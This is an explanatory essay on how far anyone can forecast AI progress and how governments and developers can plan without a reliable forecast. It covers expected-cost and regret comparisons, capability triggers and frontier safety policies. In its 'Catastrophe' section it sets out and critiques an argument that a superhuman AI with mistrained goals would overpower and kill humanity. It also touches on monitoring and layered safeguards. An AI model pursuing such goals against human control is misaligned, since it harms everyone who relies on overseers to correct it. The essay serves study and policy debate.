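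The two coins differ in how new evidence should change the forecast. Suppose each comes up heads eight times in ten tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the coin known to be fair, but it rises to 75% for the other coin if every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand. Most probabilities about AI are like those for the second coin, so a reader should expect them to move a lot. Alexander gave a 33% chance of extinction from AI in one essay and 20% by 2100 in another.

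He also points out that the best forecasters are well calibrated. This is good evidence that people can give useful probabilities for events that have never happened, such as the impeachment of a particular president. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for extinction, because nobody can check how well calibrated those forecasts are.

### Do choices imply odds?

Defenders of probability also argue that people reveal their odds by what they do. On Astral Codex Ten, someone gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A reader offered a bet in which the forecaster would win $3,000 if this happened and lose $1,000 if it didn't. At exactly 25%, the bet breaks even on average. A forecaster who refuses it may believe the chance is lower, dislike risk, or think money will matter less once such AI exists.

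People who believe in Knightian uncertainty answer that someone can sensibly refuse both sides of the bet if they think the chance lies between 10% and 40% and can't narrow it further. Taking the bet loses $600 on average if the chance is 10%, and taking the other side loses the same amount if it is 40%. Refusing shows that they have a range in mind, not a single number. But many choices don't allow a refusal. A student who picks a four-year degree is acting on some view of which jobs will exist when they graduate, even if they have never put a number on that view.

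In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani rejects the idea that a rational choice requires odds. He recommends proposing ideas and criticising them until only one survives, with more effort spent on more important decisions. This describes well how people improve a plan, but it helps less when two plans survive and time runs out, because people then have to judge which danger is more likely. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that the theorems in favour of Bayesian reasoning don't fully cover complicated real situations and often allow other methods to be correct.

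People can give probabilities for the future of AI, as long as they treat them as rough and explain them. A confident prediction needs more support, because someone who gives an outcome a 99% probability claims to have ruled out nearly every alternative. Confident predictions of utopia, catastrophe and stagnation each have to rule out different alternatives.

### Great benefit soon

The best-known hopeful forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His main prediction, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This roughly tenfold speedup depends on four assumptions.

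1. AI of this kind will exist soon. Amodei puts this question aside for the purposes of the essay.
2. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding biology back.
3. Slow experiments, clinical trials and poor data won't cancel most of the gain.
4. The AI does what people want and nobody causes a disaster with it. Amodei says he is describing a world in which "everything goes right".

He gives evidence for the second assumption. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing.

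The third assumption is harder to defend. If 30% of a treatment's development time goes into experiments that nobody can hurry, even instant thinking would make development only 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require those experiments to take up no more than 10% of the original time. Amodei replies that most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. This would increase the number of new treatments each year, but it wouldn't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the last. He accepts that such series exist and that some human studies take decades.

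The lack of a theory of deep learning mostly affects the first and fourth assumptions. People can study how much extra intelligence would help biology without knowing why neural networks generalise, because the answer depends largely on biology. Amodei also makes his forecasts conditional, calls them guesses and says that nobody can know the future with any certainty, so his essay is not a confident prediction of utopia.

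Amodei has been bolder about the first assumption elsewhere. According to Sarma and colleagues, he said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. That forecast can be checked by January 2028, which is a point in its favour. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that uncertainty helps technology companies sell promises about a distant and undefined future, because nobody can check those promises now. This criticism applies only partly to Amodei's medical forecast. The forecast has a deadline, but it is counted from the arrival of powerful AI, and people may disagree about whether powerful AI has arrived.

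### Catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

1. Developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't design them part by part, a contrast that the book's website draws in *Resources for Chapter 2*. They therefore can't choose a system's goals directly.
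2. The goals that training produces will differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Almost any such goal, if a much more intelligent system pursued it without limit, would leave no room for people.
4. People could not stop that system.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is conditional, so its conclusion would be the same whether superhuman AI arrived in 2028 or 2080. It starts from the same fact as the argument for wide error bars, which is that nobody understands what training produces, but they are nearly certain of their conclusion.

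Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their explanation of how this is possible. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will end up. Similarly, a person who buys one lottery ticket can be almost sure of losing without knowing which numbers will come up. In both cases, nearly every path leads to the same result. The book includes a detailed story of extinction, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story isn't a prediction and that events could go in many other ways.

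Arguments of this form can be very good, but they require some knowledge of how likely the different paths are, not only a list of them. Physicists know that the molecules have vastly more ways to spread out as water than to stay locked in a crystal at that temperature, and that nothing steers them towards the rare exceptions. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million tickets and the draw favours none of them. If a player learned five of the winning numbers in advance, the chance of guessing the sixth would be 1 in 44.

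Training steers a model towards some solutions over others. In the two-weight example, infinitely many solutions fitted the data, but gradient descent always reached the same one when it started from zero. Counting the solutions would have suggested that reaching any particular one was almost impossible. Similarly, we can learn little about the risk from AI by counting the goals that would be fatal to humanity unless we know which goals training favours. The example doesn't show that training is safe, because the solution gradient descent reached could still be wrong on new data.

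A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If the catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, and each bad answer has an independent chance of 80%, the overall chance is about 51%. For the overall chance to reach 97%, each bad answer would need a 99% chance.

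Repeated attempts could strengthen the argument. If 20 developers each built a superhuman AI and each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. The details of any one attempt would then matter less, as with the molecules in the ice. But the attempts would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and could learn from a failure that didn't kill everyone.

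A more modest conclusion does hold in every future where the theory is still missing: no developer can show in advance that a superhuman AI would be safe. That is a serious reason for concern. Concluding that death is nearly certain requires knowing what training produces, and the argument starts from the premise that nobody knows this. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

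### A technical plateau

People who expect a plateau point to faults that have lasted through many generations of models, such as unreliable reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Marcus and LeCun trace these faults to the basic design of language models. This diagnosis alone does not justify a confident prediction of stagnation.

1. The faults come from the design, so more compute, better data and reinforcement learning won't cure them.
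2. The faults are serious enough to stop progress that matters, even when models can use tools and check their own work.
3. Nobody will find a better design for a long time.

There is already strong evidence against the second assumption, because models with these faults helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The third conflicts with the sceptics' own best point, because if nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come, the sceptics can't say they are decades away. Sarma and colleagues describe a version that tries to avoid this conflict, in which current AI lacks the creativity to invent its own replacement, so progress has to wait for people. But people have produced major new methods every few years, and there are now far more AI researchers than before.

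The leading sceptics are also less confident of stagnation than their reputation suggests. LeCun, for example, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer.

Alexander asks what someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age t changes within the next s years is:

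chance of change = s / (t + s)

He dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it would change within two years was therefore 2/(7+2), or 22%. By the same formula, the chance was 42% within five years, so a plateau is quite possible even on this defence of extrapolation.

The rule's estimate also depends on the starting date. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance of a change within two years falls to 12.5%. If reasoning models began a new trend in 2024, the chance rises to 50%. Choosing between these dates requires knowledge that someone in complete ignorance wouldn't have. The formula also doesn't distinguish a slowdown from an acceleration, so it doesn't support a confident prediction of either.

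### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, however capable the models become, because organisations, laws and physical equipment change slowly. The essay is sometimes grouped with predictions of a plateau, but their forecast doesn't require AI progress to stall or depend on a theory of deep learning. It assumes that people will adopt AI much as they adopted earlier technologies, and that better AI won't remove the obstacles to its own use.

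Some history supports the prediction of stagnation. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across manufacturing took two to four decades to rise, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also cite a study of Danish workers that found little effect from AI on the wider economy up to early 2024. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and software can spread without anyone rebuilding a factory. The Danish data also end before AI could carry out long tasks by itself.

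Slow early results are hard to interpret because companies may have to spend years reorganising before they benefit from a new technology. A technology that will eventually transform the economy can therefore look at first like one that never will. The choice of historical comparison is also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the industrial revolution as a guide to the risk of extinction from AI, yet the case for slow adoption relies on electricity and other past technologies. The comparison for adoption is more reasonable, because a company that adopts AI has a lot in common with one that adopted electric motors. It would become less reasonable if AI began to do the reorganising itself.

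### Four bad inferences from uncertainty

#### All outcomes are equally likely

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called extinction a "distant possibility, just like every other future" and concluded that society should go ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* objects that this treats every imaginable future as equally likely. Suppose a huge alien ship approached the Earth. By the same reasoning, someone could list 99 harmless explanations and one deadly one and put the risk at 1%, then halve that estimate by thinking of another 100 harmless explanations.

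Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If this person applied the rule separately to utopia, catastrophe and stagnation, the three probabilities would add up to 150%. Alexander avoids this in practice because he thinks everyone knows something about AI, including that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The probabilities are then based on that knowledge rather than on the 50% rule.

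Cowen thinks destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who discuss the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. This is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios, but it doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe is low.

#### The truth is probably in the middle

Amodei expects a mixture of two extremes, one in which superhuman AI transforms the world within days and one in which it adds very little. He has specific reasons, such as the speed of experiments. Without such reasons, a moderate forecast is no safer than an extreme one. In the earlier example of AI doing its own research, the tenth doubling of efficiency took about four months if the return to research was 1.2 and almost five years if it was 0.8. If those were the only possibilities and equally likely, a forecast of the average, about two and a half years, would be wrong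 in either case.

#### Uncertain means far off

For someone who expects AGI around 2050, greater uncertainty is a reason to worry more about the next few years, not less, because it makes early arrival more likely. The table starts from a median of 24 years from now and widens the forecast without moving the median. It assumes a lognormal distribution, so AGI is as likely to arrive within 12 years as it is to take more than 48.

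| Range that holds 80% of the probability | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 48 years | 0.2% | 5% | 9% |
| 6 to 96 years | 7% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 to 144 years | 13% | 27% | 30% |

The narrow forecast puts almost no probability on AGI within five years. Doubling the forecast's width on this scale raises that probability to about one in 14 and also raises the probability of a very long wait.

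People who expect AGI very soon should be troubled by the same arithmetic. If their median forecast is three years away and 80% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 6 years, the chance of waiting more than ten years is only about 1%. If the range widens to between nine months and 12 years, with the same median, that chance rises to 13%.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies similar reasoning to sceptics who think AGI needs a new approach. Transformers appeared nine years before the essay, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, and a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. These are the chances of discovering a new approach, which might not be the right one, so the chance of AGI in that time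 could be much lower.

#### Only the other side has to prove its case

Alexander says that people who predict a plateau must either present a model of AI progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who warn of extinction, because those warnings are used to justify limits on everyone else's freedom. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on their AI Snake Oil essay, replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk also needs evidence.

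These writers are partly addressing different questions. One is whether a government must justify a restriction before imposing it. This is a matter of political legitimacy, and a society can reasonably answer yes. The other is whether a claim is likely to be true. According to Alexander, some experts said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, and treated this as a reason to believe that it couldn't. They had no evidence for that belief either. Anyone who puts a probability close to 0% or 100% on any outcome has to explain why.

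### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups.

| Group | Main assumption | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current designs are enough, with gradual improvements | AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | Deep learning needs important new ideas, or a replacement | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, or in the 2050s or later |
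| Economic sceptics | Obstacles to adoption matter more than ability | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, whenever AGI arrives |

The first two groups disagree about whether current designs are enough. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both groups expect such models to score higher on benchmarks, so the useful test is whether they can also solve unfamiliar problems that need causal reasoning or many steps. Researchers would first have to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from skilful reuse of familiar examples, which nobody has fully managed.

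The dispute with the economic sceptics will be harder to settle, because the number of users can grow fast even if their use is shallow, and productivity figures can be weak even if a transformation has just begun. Sarma and colleagues suspect that people may have to wait for much more capable systems and see how they deal with the obstacles.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Developers hold most of the evidence that could settle this, as they do for the causes of Anthropic's acceleration.

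Even clear answers to these questions would not settle whether to expect utopia or catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues class Amodei as a scaling maximalist and use *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of the same position, although it describes a far more dangerous future than his essay does. The two differ on whether developers can control the systems they build and on what people will do with them. Scaling curves and adoption figures provide little evidence about either.

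Some disagreement also comes from differences in method. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argues that people keep underestimating AI because they find exponential growth hard to grasp. Its main example is a University of Pennsylvania paper, which claimed that the growth in METR's time horizons was an S-curve about to flatten. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Alexander adds that official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off and falling birth rates to stabilise, but both trends continued.

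These are chosen examples, and someone else could choose aircraft speeds, which did level off. The new models showed that the plateau hadn't started when the paper said it would, but one could still come. Still, waiting for direct evidence is risky when change is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold while someone waits a year for better data. Extrapolation carries a different risk, that the curve will continue but stop tracking what people care about. METR's horizons, for example, are already much longer than the ones implied by OpenAI's data on its researchers' own tasks.

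## How can governments and developers decide without a reliable forecast?

Governments and AI developers have to decide before anyone settles these disagreements. A legislature that waits to learn whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 has in effect chosen to do without new laws for now. Analysts who plan for floods, droughts and climate change have long faced the same problem, and some of their methods for choosing a plan without a trusted forecast also apply to AI.

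### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners usually work out the most likely future, then look for the plan that suits it best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways this goes wrong. People may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they may trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

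In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast and look for futures in which the plan would fail.

1. The people responsible agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make a plan fail.
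4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, compare the benefit with the cost, and test again.

In 2007 RAND used this method to test a 25-year plan that a Southern California water agency had made without considering climate change. In about 120 of 200 possible futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs came from a combination of three conditions: rainfall declined by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could then prepare for that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

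The method can also reveal when a conclusion depends on one assumption. When Congress debated whether to renew federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government bodies predicted that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the result.

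Nobody has a model of AI progress as good as models of water supplies, but robust decision making needs a model only to work out what follows from each set of assumptions, not to predict which set is right. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a LessWrong post, suggests building software models of the parts of the problem that interest many AI policy groups. Planners can also test written rules without a simulation. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests universities' published policies against AI that first assists with an activity, then does delegated parts of it, and finally replaces the person.

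### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government has three options. It can impose strict safety rules now. It can prepare by paying for tests of AI systems and drafting rules that take effect if AI crosses an agreed threshold. Or it can wait until serious harm occurs. The table gives the total cost of each policy, including any damage from AI, in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

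| Policy | Rapid progress | Steady progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait | 120 | 30 | 0 |

A policy's expected cost is the sum of its costs in each possible future, each multiplied by that future's probability. An adviser who gives rapid progress a probability of 60%, steady progress 30% and a plateau 10% would put the expected cost of acting now at 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 36. A more sceptical adviser might give the same futures probabilities of 5%, 20% and 75%.

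A planner can also compare policies by regret. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) defines a policy's regret in a given future as the difference between its performance and that of the best available policy. If progress is rapid, waiting leads to a loss of 120 and acting now to a loss of 40, so the regret from waiting is 80.

| Policy | Expected cost, first adviser | Expected cost, sceptical adviser | Largest regret |
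|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | **36** | 30.5 | 30 (plateau) |
| Prepare | 43 | 14.5 | **20** (rapid progress) |
| Wait | 81 | **12** | 80 (rapid progress) |

The first adviser would act now and the sceptic would wait, but preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. The answers differ because expected cost weights each future by its probability. The sceptic multiplies the cost of 120 by only 5%, so it adds just 6 to the expected cost. The regret rule does not use probabilities, so a government that follows it would prepare even if it were almost certain of a plateau.

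RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that Washington prepare for difficult trade-offs and find practical steps it can take today. A planner who applied its title literally would go further and compare only the highest cost of each policy. That planner would act now, because the highest cost of doing so is 40, compared with 60 or 120 for the other policies.

Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. If the chance of steady progress stays at 20%, preparing has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of rapid progress is between about 9% and 45%. Two advisers who put the chance of rapid progress at 15% and 40% can therefore both support preparing, even though they disagree a great deal about the future of AI.

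### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to monitor and what to change if a particular trend appears. In the water example, the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. Adding this rule, with no other change to the agency's early steps, cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25.

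AI developers already use triggers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability levels that require stronger safeguards, and have committed to halt or withhold a model that lacks them. Anthropic has also proposed a condition under which a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same level without them.

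For governments, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the RAND team thinks governments should prepare for early AGI in the same way. It gives two examples of triggers that should make officials revise plans based on slow progress:

- AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.
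- AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

The team also matches each kind of policy to the evidence that should change it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, even before its release. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Help for displaced workers can respond to measured job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance because that takes years.

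Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to start a reassessment, not to dictate the response like automatic "trip wires". This is because people find it hard to choose a threshold in advance and then disagree about its importance when AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional exams and spread quickly among consumers, but neither milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

### Would anyone know that AI had crossed a trigger?

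The software trigger is less exact than it looks. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the threshold is 80 hours. A public model will reach that threshold in about May 2027 if the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months. But the factor-of-2.3 error that ErnestScribbler described could put that date anywhere from the end of December 2026 to September 2027. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about seven months if METR's curve had a slope of 1.

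One could also argue that AI has already met the condition, since it has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language. To prevent this, officials would have to choose in advance the tasks, the success rate and the organisation that measures it. They would also need tests that include tasks too hard for current models. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide margin of error that nobody could have said whether the model had crossed a 10-hour threshold, or even a 40-hour one.

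The research trigger would be even harder for outsiders to check, because developers hold the evidence. But even with Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. An auditor with similar rights could, without publishing a company's data, announce that the company had crossed a trigger. Sarma and colleagues want developers to record the automation of their research in a standard way, but expect companies to be reluctant to go first.

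### Safety measures for an unknown date

Google DeepMind's safety plan accounts for uncertainty about dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but that it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They define highly capable AI as AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

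They therefore want an "anytime" approach, using safeguards that a developer could quickly add to current systems. These include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their behaviour and limiting who can use them. The plan leaves out more basic research that might take many years, even though such research could eventually make AI safer.

Shah and colleagues also describe what would happen if their other assumptions failed. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink too. If a new approach replaced today's methods, they would have to fundamentally rethink many of their plans. This reliance on today's methods is a serious weakness if nobody can foresee the next breakthrough. The plan also depends on AI not making large, sudden jumps in ability while compute and research effort grow gradually. If it did, developers might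 have no chance to test their safeguards on slightly weaker systems first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report recommends no particular policy, but it describes measures whose value depends little on when AGI arrives, such as protecting critical infrastructure and using several safeguards together. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if the same attacks got past all three.

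### Will the triggers come too late?

If AI progress is fast, a government may not have time to act on a warning. Suppose a safety law takes a year to pass and should be in force before AI can complete four-week projects, or 160 hours of work. If the length of the projects AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the government would have to start on the law when AI reaches 16-hour projects, which the best public models have already passed. If it doubles every seven months, the government could wait until AI reaches projects of about 49 hours.

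Recent evidence makes this objection more pressing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster, so he now expects full automation of that research sooner. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. In the invented example, if a late trigger raised the cost of preparing from 60 to 90 under rapid progress, the worst regret from waiting for the trigger would be 50, and acting now would have the smallest worst regret.

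Governments can reduce the delay by doing the slow work before the trigger is reached. If a legislature had already passed the safety law and officials needed only a month to activate it, the trigger could be set at about 130 hours, even with the faster doubling time. Sarma and colleagues also recommend following several indicators in real time because annual reviews would be too slow. Shah and colleagues expect that developers may need AI to do more of the safety research to keep it from falling behind.

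Setting the trigger lower gives more warning but causes more false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while a missed warning lets harm build up unnoticed.

### Is a robust plan worth its cost?

Some people argue that governments should prepare early because they lose less by preparing too much than too little. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any expense, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue as a result.

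A robust plan can also be too vague to help. Few people would object to more technical expertise in government, but that advice doesn't tell a minister how much to buy or what to give up for it. The water agency dealt with this problem by comparing what each proposed addition achieved with how hard it would be to carry out. Adopting every addition would have removed nearly all the high-cost futures, but the agency chose an easier plan that left 25 of them.

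Some preparations would also help if no catastrophe happened. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers scenarios with different costs from AI accidents and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority to make promises more specific. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could put up money they would lose if they failed to act. Companies have reasons to resist this, because everyone shares the benefits of caution while the company that slows down bears much of the burden.

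### Do probability judgements come back in?

The dispute over whether anyone can give probabilities for the future of AI also affects the regret rule, because someone has to choose which futures to test. Leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the government in the example left out the plateau because it seemed too unlikely, acting now would have a largest regret of only 10 and would replace preparing as the recommended policy.

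Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds raises a similar problem. If analysts add more dry futures to a test of a water plan, the plan will fail more often even though nothing about the climate has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measures of robustness may implicitly rely on probabilities, though they think the worry may be answerable.

They also compare the search for a plan that is good enough in many futures with approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose a policy in the example gets one vote for each future in which its regret is 20 or less. Preparing gets three votes, while acting now and waiting get two each. If the limit is 10, all three policies get two votes. Planners therefore still have to decide what counts as good enough, and giving each future one vote is a choice to weight them equally.

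Another approach is to use explicit probabilities without insisting on a single set. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate study that compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. The researchers tested both policies in many possible futures, then mapped which did better under different probabilities. The combination was preferable when severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. A government can do the same for AI. In the invented example, it would have to judge whether the chance of rapid progress lies between 9% and 45%, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of exactly 23%.
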